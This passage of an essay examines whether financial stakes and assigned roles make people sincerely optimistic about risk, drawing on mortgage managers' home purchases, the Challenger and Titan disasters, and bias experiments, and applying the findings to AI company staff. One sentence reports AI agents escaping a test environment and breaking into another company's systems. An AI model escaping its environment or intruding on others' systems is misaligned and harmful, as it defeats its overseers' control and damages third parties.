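Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked up what these managers did with their own homes. They drew names at random from the 1,760 people registered for the industry's largest conference, in Las Vegas in January 2006, and added extra names from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. They excluded people who worked on credit cards or student loans, and stopped when they had found 400 managers in public records. Most were vice-presidents or managing directors, who understood how the loans were priced but didn't run their companies.

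They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also did well in the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The lawyers were about as old as the managers, worked in the same places, and stood in for well-off Americans in general.

House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. A manager who foresaw this could have sold a house in 2004, 2005 or 2006. He might have kept it despite his worries, because crashes are hard to time and moving is inconvenient, but he should at least have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one. His property deals should also have turned out better than other people's. Any home he did buy should have been modest for his income,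 because a crash would also end his bonuses.

| Per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Second or dearer homes bought, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Second or dearer homes bought, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
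| Second or dearer homes bought, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers didn't sell early, and they bought more houses than either of the other groups in all three years. Only the gap with the analysts in 2005 is too large to attribute to chance. After adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, that gap is about 7 purchases per 100 homeowners, or some 20 extra houses among roughly 300 owners. The gap was wider in southern California, where the bubble was much bigger than in New York, but that comparison is based on only 52 people.

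The managers' houses also did worse as investments than the analysts' did. By the end of 2010, the managers' estimated return since 2000 was 4.5 percentage points lower, and 2.7 of those points came from the homes they had bought and sold during that period. The average price they paid rose from 3.2 times their income before the bubble to 3.4 times during it, and the analysts' average rose similarly.

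A manager who had already received several large bonuses might have bought a beach house for pleasure and not minded losing money on it. Comparing the managers with the analysts only partly rules this out, because the managers' recorded incomes rose by 37% going into the bubble years and the analysts' by 16%. These figures are unreliable, since they come from mortgage applications and probably leave out some pay. Cheng and colleagues reply that someone buying for pleasure would have kept the house, whereas the managers sold many of their bubble-era purchases in 2007 and 2008, apparently because they had lost their jobs. The managers' second homes were also more likely than the analysts' to be flats, which suggests that they planned to rent some of them out.

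Property records wouldn't show whether a manager had also bet against housing, but such bets were difficult and expensive, and someone making them would be unlikely to buy another house. The managers also don't seem to have planned to leave the bank with the loss. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price, like other buyers, and showed no preference for states where lenders can't easily pursue a defaulter's other assets.

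The 2002 figures complicate this interpretation, because the managers outbought the analysts by almost the same margin that year, when it was a very good time to buy a house. The managers may have bought more because they liked owning property, not because they grew more confident as the bubble grew. Even so, they would have stopped buying if they had seen a crash coming.

So most of these managers probably didn't foresee the crash, but it is much harder to show that their pay blinded them to it. The analysts and lawyers were buying homes too, and Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't explain why the managers were unaware, or rule out that a careful person with the same information would have missed the bubble. The best hint that pay mattered is that managers who sold mortgage securities did 6 percentage points worse with their own homes than managers who bought the securities. But banks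 may have picked enthusiasts to do the selling. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers did better with their homes than the managers, so some people close to the market may have seen the danger more clearly.

The managers could also have been dishonest about their products while sincerely believing that house prices in general would hold up. In emails that came out in later lawsuits, people in the business called some of the securities garbage, but they could have thought those loans were bad without expecting house prices to fall.

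### The shuttle engineers and their managers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The managers who approved the launch were not on board, so they suffered less from their optimism than the mortgage managers did, and their approval is weaker evidence of what they believed. But the case is rare in that people in different jobs gave numerical estimates of the same risk.

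The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the low ones.

If the chance of a loss on each flight is *p*, the chance of at least one loss in 100 flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. At 1 in 100, that is 63%. At 1 in 100,000, it is 0.1%, so NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in a thousand programmes of 100 flights. NASA actually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, which is far closer to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

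Feynman also gives separate estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per flight | Chance of at least one failure in 100 flights |
|---|---|---|
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 63% to 87% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 28% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
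| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle. This suggests that the independent engineer was too pessimistic, but it hardly helps to choose among the other three estimates.

Incentives explain some of this pattern. The engineer with the least to lose gave the highest estimate of the risk of failure, and the manufacturer's staff gave a much lower one than NASA's own engineers. Feynman thought managers might have been assuring the government of success to keep the money coming, in which case they didn't believe their own figure of 1 in 100,000. But the Marshall engineers depended on the same budget and still estimated the risk at 1 in 300.

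The managers may also have known less. Feynman alternatively suggested that they sincerely believed their figure, which he said would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. But O-ring damage came up in pre-launch reviews, so managers knew about at least some of the risk. And Rocketdyne's engineers, who presumably knew the engines as well as anyone, were over thirty times as confident as Marshall's.

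The managers' role probably explains much of the rest. In a 1985 document, NASA argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be. Someone whose job is to certify flights might start with 1 in 100,000 as a standard the shuttle had to meet and, after repeating it for years, mistake it for a measurement. This is a guess, since Feynman talked informally to a small number of people, who differed in role, information and incentive all at once.

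### Titan

Stockton Rush risked his life on his own product. He ran OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan, whose carbon-fibre hull was glued to titanium ends. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded about 3,350 metres down, killing Rush, who was piloting, and the four people with him. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) records more than five years of warnings. Those up to 2019 concerned an earlier hull, which OceanGate later replaced.

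| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | The director of marine operations listed 26 components that needed attention and argued for more tests of the hull | Rush told him that their approaches were opposite, and OceanGate fired him four days later |
| Spring 2018 | More than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices | Rush phoned the organiser to complain |
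| April 2019 | A submersible owner who had dived in Titan heard cracks like gunshots and suspected a flaw in the hull | Rush planned up to five more dives, partly to record more of the sounds |
| Spring 2019 | The director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic, and a pilot then found a large crack | OceanGate fired the director, and retired the hull after further tests |
| Summer 2022 | A contractor passed on customers' worries about a loud bang in the new hull | A manager told her she lacked "an explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home |
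| June 2023 | Customers feared that a violent accident at the surface had damaged the hull | Rush told them that Titan was basically "indestructible" |

Rush's behaviour suggests he believed this. In December 2018 he took the first hull down to 3,939 metres alone. In the year before his death, he advanced the company $1.85 million. OceanGate left Titan outdoors for most of a Canadian winter and apparently never replied to an offer of a $1,750 cover, which is hard to understand if Rush thought the hull he was going to dive in was faulty. *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that a second federal inquiry found OceanGate didn't know the hull was damaged.

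Rush also deceived people. When OceanGate called off its 2019 expedition, it blamed trouble with the support ship and didn't tell customers about the crack. It later added the scrapped hull's 49 dives to the new hull's total. Rush seems to have misled people about the evidence while believing the vessel was safe, perhaps because he saw little harm in hiding facts that might worry passengers. An executive who lies about details may therefore still believe his main claim.

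Rush's dives in Titan show that he thought the risk was worth taking, but not that he thought it was as safe as he said. A man who had put his money and reputation into a company might accept a 1 in 50 chance of dying to save it. On 12 June 2023, a customer heard him say, after weeks of failed attempts, that he would get a dive in "even if it kills me". People say such things without meaning them, but he doesn't sound like someone weighing the odds calmly.

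The US Coast Guard attributes Rush's decisions to overconfidence, pressure to keep diving and a shortage of money. The shortage was worst in 2022 and 2023, when OceanGate asked staff to go without pay for a time. Rush had been dismissing warnings since 2018, so that crisis can't be what first made him overconfident. He already had a company to protect in 2018, and he also wanted to be remembered as an innovator, which would have been hard to give up however much money he had.

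Rush's death shows that someone can risk his life on a judgment and still make it badly. The heads of AI companies would share everyone else's fate in a global catastrophe, but that is not enough reason to trust their judgment. Their willingness to go on building is also weaker evidence of confidence than his diving was, because Rush could have saved himself by staying ashore, while an AI executive who resigned would still be in danger if a competitor built the same thing.

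### When sincere optimism flourishes

Wrong beliefs about safety can last a long time when failures are rare. Before Challenger, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, and nearly 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as managers did. The record therefore ruled out a failure rate as high as 1 in 5, but gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure to the engineers'. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight settled the question, because it was nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' figure.

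Before an accident, the evidence is often ambiguous enough to support optimism. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't expected the rings to erode at all. He wrote that a new bridge has no safety factor if its normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, even if the bridge is still standing. NASA also relaxed its standards for cracked turbine blades in the main engines. Aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

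Rush at least named a warning sign in advance. He said the hull would become quiet after its early dives, and that new noises after that would mean danger. It became quiet in 2021, after dives to the Titanic, but became noisy again in 2022. Rush kept diving, perhaps because he found his several trips to the wreck and back more persuasive than data on the hull's noise.

By then few people at OceanGate could stop Rush. A director of engineering had blocked the 2019 expedition by refusing to approve it, and in 2023 Rush left that job vacant. Firing dissenters makes a leader's confidence look better supported than it is, because the people who remain either agree with him or keep quiet. Optimism doesn't depend on firing them, though. NASA's managers were optimistic even though their engineers kept their jobs, and nobody seems to have needed to silence the managers on Wall Street.

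An interest in success does not always lead people to fool themselves. The group that wrote the shuttle's flight software also depended on the shuttle programme, yet Feynman thought its checking was of the highest quality. A separate team tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and the group treated any error that team found as very serious.

AI has had no catastrophe, so its safety record is even less informative than the shuttle's was in 1985. People can interpret the incidents it has had either way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, which their designers hadn't intended, and broke into another company's systems. An optimist could find the limited damage reassuring, but NASA was reassured in the same way by limited, unexpected damage to its O-rings.

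### The trouble with choosing disasters

These three cases are famous because they ended badly, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 risky ventures each have a confident leader who overrules a worried engineer, and 20 end in disaster. Anyone who studies only those 20 will find an overruled warning every time and may conclude that confidence leads to disaster. But the other 980 leaders overruled warnings too, and nobody investigated them. Investigators also look much harder for warnings after an accident than before one. Even the mortgage managers' home purchases look foolish only because prices fell. If prices had kept rising, those purchases would look shrewd, as the ones from 2002 do.

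The remedy is to count the successes too. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer whose testimony Feynman used, did this for solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's boosters. He found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. Nobody seems to have made a similar count of executives who were confident in their own risky products.

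Insiders in some risky industries have been confident and right, including those in commercial submersibles. According to the US Coast Guard, established deep-sea protocols had helped give these vessels a strong safety record before Titan. The people who build them and sell dives in them have much the same interest as Rush had in believing that deep diving is safe. They were right to trust their own vessels, and many of them also correctly judged that his was unsafe.

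In 2018, before the accident, a listener could have told OceanGate from an established builder by how each planned to test its hulls. OceanGate's former director of marine operations told the inquiry that one such builder, Triton Submarines, pressure-tests a hull before building the rest of the vessel. A bad hull would then fail with nobody inside, whereas Rush proposed to test his first hull with himself and others aboard.

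## Experiments on whether pay changes belief

Rush and the mortgage managers chose their own businesses, so nobody can tell whether their stakes made them confident or their confidence led them to take the stakes. An experimenter can remove that doubt by randomly assigning people a stake in one conclusion or another. The groups should then start with the same views on average. If their views differ later, the difference reflects induced beliefs, which people hold only because of their pay, role or position.

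### How an experiment separates belief from assertion

Someone who stands to gain from a conclusion may only pretend to believe it. To test for this, researchers ask people for their judgments in private, where pretending gains them nothing, and pay them for correct answers (an "accuracy incentive"). People who were pretending should then say what they really believe. If people's answers are still biased, they probably believe what they are saying.

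Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used a form of accuracy pay at debating tournaments that shows how the method works and where it is weak. Each debater stated a probability *r* that some claim was true, and that answer set the debater's chance of winning a cash prize:

chance of winning = 1 − (*R* − *r*)²

Here *R* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A debater who thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true can expect a 76% chance of the prize if she says 60%, but only 72% if she says 80%. Exaggerating lowers her chance by the square of the exaggeration, in this case 0.2², or 4 percentage points. She therefore earns most on average by reporting her true belief, but exaggerating by only 4 percentage points costs her an average of about 8 cents from a €50 prize. Paying for accuracy is therefore much better at exposing large exaggerations than small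 ones, and researchers have to rely on privacy for the small ones.

Researchers can detect this kind of bias without knowing the right answer. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) points out that an event has only one true probability, so if two randomly assigned groups systematically disagree about it, at least one must be wrong. This helps with questions like AI risk, where nobody knows the answer, but it doesn't show which group is biased or whether both are.

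### Learning your side before the evidence or after it

Linda Babcock and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments for *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed how much a real judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what they thought a neutral person would call a fair settlement. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a payment out of $10, with each dollar standing for $10,000. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and both sides paid legal fees for the delay.

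Some participants learned their role before reading the testimony, while others learned it only after reading the testimony and making their guesses. Both groups saw the same facts and knew their roles before bargaining began, so only the order differed. In a review of earlier experiments, Schwardmann and colleagues report that the gap between the two sides' guesses was about $25,500 wider when people learned their role first, a difference equal to most of the award. Pairs who learned their roles first also failed to settle more often.

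The timing is good evidence that people weren't pretending, because someone who only wanted to talk up her case could do so whenever she learned which side she was on. The likely explanation, which Autor gives, is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

The effect is probably smaller than this first experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory and got results in the same direction, but the effect on guesses about the judge fell from 0.93 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) to 0.39. Their Bayesian analysis of the new settlement rates favoured the hypothesis that knowing one's role had no effect. They still called the replication a success, which seems fair for the direction of the effect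 but generous given its size.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. Students playing the plaintiff guessed that the award would be about $21,800 higher than those playing the defendant did. Among other students, who had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing, the gap was about $4,700, too small to distinguish from chance. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest. In earlier work, the same researchers had only told people about the bias, which had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

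The students who listed weaknesses had no less interest in winning than the others. They had apparently been overlooking evidence they already had, and could use it once someone made them look at it.

These experiments gave people a side to argue as well as a financial interest. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing pay alone. Participants recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Some advisers heard about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only after they had privately formed a view. Those who heard about it before evaluating gave more biased advice, and knowing early also affected what they believed about the investments and which they preferred.

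An adviser who cared only about money would take the commission either way. The difference suggests that many people would give bad advice only if they could avoid noticing that it was bad, and that this was harder once they had evaluated the investments honestly. The bias persisted when advisers had only a flimsy justification for recommending the investment that paid them, but disappeared when the experimenters removed every justification.

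According to Schwardmann and colleagues, however, advisers in this experiment earned nothing for answering the question about beliefs accurately. An adviser who had just recommended an investment could have claimed to believe in it to seem consistent. The same review describes a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche that avoids this problem by having advisers choose an investment for themselves. Those who had been offered a commission to recommend one asset were about 17 percentage points more likely to choose it with their own money at stake. The experiment had only 99 participants, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

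### Whether the amount of money matters

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether more pay distorts belief more. They put 112 people in groups of four. Two people in each group negotiated the sale of a company called E-Settle, and the other two each advised one of the negotiators as an agent. All four read the same information. The agents gave their clients a valuation, then gave the experimenter another that nobody else would see. An agent earned $3 if this second valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors.

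The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both averages were outside the range that earned the bonus. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts'.

Moore and colleagues paid agents in three different ways, and the agents' private valuations did not differ significantly between them. Some got a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive a further payment if the client chose to give it. Even the agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing if their client did well, favoured their client's side. The researchers conclude that working for someone affected private judgment more than the financial incentive did.

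This result is some evidence against the view that shares alone explain optimism about AI. But only 56 of the participants were agents, so each payment method had fewer than twenty, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The payments were also tiny, with an agent who wanted a higher price earning only $2 from a $4 million increase.

In a follow-up, Moore and colleagues paid every agent the same flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met their client, while others chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. The gap between the two sides' valuations was $5.2 million this time, and getting to know the client made no significant difference either. Agents were also overconfident. 57% accepted a bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were that close.

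Professional training may not protect people from this. Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. This is a weaker test of belief, because the cases were hypothetical and nobody earned anything for accuracy. But the auditors had reason to be careful, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form had the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

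Spamann found that a role can affect people's predictions within the hour, even without pay. He had 391 law students argue a real insider-trading case in class, in randomly assigned roles. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Students who had played judges were in between. Some students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

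Most of these students had known their role for about 40 minutes. One class had known for five days, and the gap between its two sides was, if anything, smaller. Spamann didn't assign the extra time at random, so this is only weak evidence that the bias forms quickly and then stops growing. He prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning", because other experiments have found that the bias continues after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to want their side to win. People may just have seen more of one side's arguments.

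### Experienced debaters and a tenfold prize

The debating tournaments are the best test of whether these effects hold outside the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate and again afterwards, the debaters answered questions for money. They estimated how likely it was that a factual claim helpful to one side was true, and how likely their side was to win most of the debates in other rooms. The second question excluded their own debate so that they couldn't justify a high estimate by their own skill.

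Before anyone knew the motions, the two sides answered the factual questions alike. Fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to separate them.

| Gap between the two sides, in percentage points | Factual claims | Which side would win elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All debaters, before the debate | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| After the debate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Less experienced debaters, before | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| More experienced debaters, before | 4.1 | 6.2 |
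| With a €5 prize for accuracy, before | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| With a €50 prize for accuracy, before | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly bring the two sides closer together, although debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards. Most of the gap on factual claims remained the next day. Debating experience more than halved the bias on facts but had no effect on debaters' confidence in their side.

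The tenfold prize made no difference to factual beliefs. It may have reduced the bias in confidence, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Under the scoring formula, debaters lost little by exaggerating a few points, even with the larger prize, so this result is weaker evidence of sincerity than the tenfold increase suggests. Better evidence is that the debaters had nothing to gain by exaggerating to a researcher.

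The debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion. The side they were to argue had no clear effect on this choice before the debate, but had a small effect afterwards. Their factual estimates seem to have shifted more readily than their values.

The effects at the tournaments were about a fifth as large as the average in the earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals prefer to publish large effects and that laboratory researchers choose topics likely to produce them. The effects at the tournaments also varied a lot between motions. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

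### Hopes and fears without a side to argue

An investor may have no role to play and no one to persuade, and may only hope that the shares go up. Research on whether hope alone changes belief has produced much more mixed results.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people identified visual patterns. Some patterns meant that the participant might get an electric shock or lose money. The actual pattern determined the outcome, so a wrong answer gave no protection. People were nevertheless worse at recognising the patterns they had reason to fear, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy reduced this effect only when people could make the pattern clearer by trying harder.

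The wishful thinking disappeared when the patterns were tied to winning money instead of losing it. Kai Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, also found no wishful thinking about financial gains. His participants stood to earn more if one of two possibilities turned out to be true, and they responded to good and bad news in much the same way.

Other results on paying people for accuracy also conflict. Schwardmann and colleagues cite one study in which payment seemed to reduce motivated beliefs and two in which larger payments had no effect. If people chose comforting beliefs by weighing the comfort against the money they would lose by being wrong, larger payments should reduce those beliefs more reliably.

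The difference between gains and losses makes these findings hard to apply to shareholders. Someone buying shares in an AI company hopes for a gain, so on this evidence she might judge its prospects fairly realistically. An employee who already counts her unvested shares as savings would experience a fall in their value as a loss. She may also fear an AI catastrophe, which can frighten people whether or not they own shares. That fear could make unpaid outsiders wishful about AI too, in which case comparing insiders with outsiders would miss part of the bias.

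### What to expect among people who build AI

The experiments suggest that AI staff will tend to believe what suits the side they work for, and that most will do so sincerely. Working for a side seems to affect beliefs at least as much as the size of the payment does. An engineer on a flat salary may therefore be nearly as biased as a colleague with $10 million in shares, and someone who sells her shares may keep the opinions she formed while she owned them.

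If a company pays a safety evaluator in shares but makes it her job to find ways a model could do harm, her shares give her a reason to be optimistic and her role gives her a reason to be pessimistic. The role had the larger effect in the E-Settle experiment, so she might be more pessimistic than colleagues who hold the same shares but whose job is to ship the model, provided that her managers really want her to find problems.

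The experiments also fit Kunda's view that wishes influence people most when the evidence is unclear. On that view, staff at AI companies should be more biased about whether researchers will solve alignment than about whether a model passed last week's test. Advisers in the commission experiment stopped giving biased advice when they ran out of justifications. AI company staff are unlikely to run out of justifications soon, because some of the arguments for building AI are good.

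The order of events also makes bias more likely. A company promises new employees shares when they join, and most of the evidence they will have to judge, from test results to accidents, arrives while they are waiting for those shares to vest. They are like the participants who learned they were plaintiffs before reading the case file. People who studied the dangers for years before joining, as Amodei did, are partly like the participants who read the file first, because they knew much of the argument before they had a stake in it. This protects their earlier conclusions from bias more than it protects their interpretation of new results.

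The two sides at the debating tournaments differed by 6 or 7 points, and on factual claims each had moved about equally far from the debates' neutral judges. If working at an AI company moved someone as far as one side moved, a 20% estimate of the risk of catastrophe might become 16% or 17%. The buyers' agents in the E-Settle experiment were 30% below the experts, and a bias of that proportion would turn 20% into 14%. Neither shift is large enough to make an alarmed person calm. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% must disagree mainly for other reasons, unless the effect is far larger in real careers than in experiments.

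The bias could be larger among AI builders and investors than in these experiments. The largest prize in the experiments that reported sums was €50, while some AI employees hold tens of millions of dollars in shares. The participants were mostly students and online workers who had known about their interest for minutes or days, and they didn't have colleagues who shared it. Years among such colleagues might add to the bias. But experts know more about their subject than the students knew about a motorcycle accident, and the experienced debaters were less biased about facts.

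Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study with much larger stakes, in which Di Tella and colleagues (2007) compared squatters in Buenos Aires, some of whom had obtained legal title to their land more or less by luck. Those who gained title came to hold more favourable views of markets than neighbours who had not. This suggests that a valuable asset can change people's opinions over many years. But owning a house also gives people experience of how property works, so the new owners may have learned something as well as persuaded themselves.

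None of these experiments asked about AI. Accuracy pay would be hard to use for the most important question, whether AI will cause human extinction, because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting it. Researchers could use it for questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether a company's next model will try to deceive its testers. They could also borrow Babcock's design by asking new recruits to assess a file of safety results and telling only half of them beforehand how many shares they would receive.

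## Why a person would come to believe what pays

The experiments suggest that people sincerely believe what suits their side, but don't explain why anyone would benefit from being wrong. Someone who underestimates a danger takes too few precautions and gets hurt more often. Self-deception about AI looks especially pointless, because shares in an AI company are worthless if AI kills everyone. An employee with $10 million in equity seems to have at least as much reason as anyone else to find out whether that will happen.

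Economists have explained why people come to believe what pays by considering how beliefs affect feelings as well as decisions. A frightening belief is unpleasant every day until the danger arrives or passes, while a reassuring but mistaken one does harm only when it leads to a bad decision. A person is better off with the mistaken belief if the fear would hurt them more than the bad decisions would.

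### Workers in a dangerous job

George Akerlof and William Dickens modeled this in 1982. In their model, higher wages draw workers into hazardous jobs, as FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) explains. Once there, the workers would rather not be afraid, so they come to believe the job is safer than it is and may turn down safety equipment worth having. According to *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), the workers in the model see the risks accurately when they choose an industry and foresee that they will deceive themselves later.

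Suppose a worker faces a 10% chance of an accident that would do him 100 units of harm, counting both money and misery. Each percentage point of risk he believes in causes him 0.8 units of fear. He can spend 4 units on equipment that prevents the accident entirely, but he will buy it only if he believes the risk is at least 4%, because 4% of 100 is 4. Believing in a higher risk would add fear without making him any safer. His best belief is therefore either 4%, the lowest that gets him to buy, or zero.

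| Price of the equipment | Lowest belief at which he buys | Cost of fear | Total cost if he buys | Total cost if he believes 0% and doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 9 | 9% | 7.2 | 16.2 | 10 |

When the equipment costs 4, he does best to believe the risk is less than half its true level and buy the equipment anyway. When it costs 9, he does best to deny the danger, although the equipment would save him an average loss of 10. He switches to denial at a price of about 5.6, so he goes without equipment priced between 5.6 and 10 even though it is worth buying. At a price of 9, a law requiring the equipment would help him, because he would be protected and could also feel safe.

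For an AI company, an extra week of testing is a cheap precaution, and shelving its best model for a year is an expensive one. If the company's staff are like this worker, they could sincerely support the extra testing while believing that shelving the model is unnecessary.

The worker also refuses some cheap precautions. Suppose another piece of equipment costs 1 but removes only a fifth of the risk. To think it worth buying, he would have to believe the risk was 5%. His total cost would then be 13: 4 in fear, 1 for the equipment and 8 for the remaining risk. His total in denial is 10, so he refuses to spend 1 to save 2. Stockton Rush's company may have passed up the cheap cover for Titan for a similar reason.

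These results depend on how strong the fear is and whether protection ends it. If fear were equivalent to losing only 0.1 per percentage point of believed risk, the worker would buy the equipment at 9, for a total loss of 9.9. He would also buy it if owning it ended his fear, because he could then believe the full 10% and lose only the 9 he paid. Many people probably do stop worrying once they have a good helmet. But nobody can buy complete protection from superintelligence, so in this respect the model may fit AI better than it fits the jobs it describes.

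Actual workers aren't as complacent as the one in the example. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a study of 496 workers in which more people thought their jobs dangerous in industries with higher injury rates. But *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) cites research in which construction workers and railway shunters underestimated the risks of routine tasks and overestimated those of rare or notorious ones. A wish to avoid fear should make workers underestimate both kinds of risk, so familiarity is the better explanation. Familiarity could also make AI engineers complacent, whatever they earn, since training a large model is routine for many of them.

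### Why a little optimism costs so little

Brunnermeier and Parker developed a more general theory, in which people hold the beliefs that give them the highest average well-being over time. Well-being includes the pleasure or dread of thinking about the future, as well as what eventually happens. They find that a small optimistic bias usually makes people noticeably happier and hardly worsens their decisions.

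Suppose the worker faces the same 10% risk but doesn't yet know the price of the equipment, which could be anything from 0 to 20 with equal probability. If he judges the risk correctly, he will buy at any price below 10. If he believes the risk is 9%, he wrongly declines to buy only when the price is between 9 and 10. That happens one time in 20 and each mistake costs him 0.5 on average, so his expected loss is 0.025. If he believes the risk is 5%, he makes a mistake one time in four and each costs him 2.5 on average, so his expected loss is 0.625. His bias is five times as large and costs 25 times as much, while the relief from fear grows much more slowly. He therefore gains from being slightly too optimistic, but may lose from being very optimistic.

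The theory implies that nearly everyone is a little too optimistic, and that people are more accurate when mistakes would hurt them more. Brunnermeier and Parker point out that weather forecasters and professional odds-makers are very accurate. An AI researcher who estimates the odds of extinction has no similar reason to be careful.

In the theory, people can be too confident only about things that are possible. Someone can overestimate their chance of winning the lottery only if they have a ticket. In the same way, a researcher can be too confident that alignment will be solved because it might be solved. Brunnermeier and Parker use the theory to predict that people overestimate the returns on what they own and like investments with a small chance of an enormous gain. Shares in a young AI company fit that description, so the theory also gives a reason to expect commercial optimism.

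### How denial spreads through a group

An employee's future also depends on what her colleagues do, and therefore on what they believe. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) considers a group whose members all see the same bad news about a joint project. Each person can accept the news and stop work, or explain it away and keep working.

The answer depends on whether people who ignore bad news help or harm everyone else. If volunteers ignore a discouraging report and keep collecting for a charity, they still do some good, which makes the report easier for everyone else to accept. But if a bank's traders ignore warnings and keep buying bad loans, they increase the losses their colleagues will share. The truth becomes more frightening, so each colleague has more reason to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

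Suppose everyone on a team is working on a project that is worth 1 to each member if it is sound and −2 if it is flawed. If everyone stops, it is worth 0. Before any news arrives, the project has an 80% chance of being sound. One researcher's work accounts for a tenth of the outcome and her colleagues' work for the rest. Then the team learns that the project is flawed.

| | Colleagues accept the news and stop | Colleagues deny it and carry on |
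|---|---|---|
| What she expects if she accepts the news | 0 | −1.8 |
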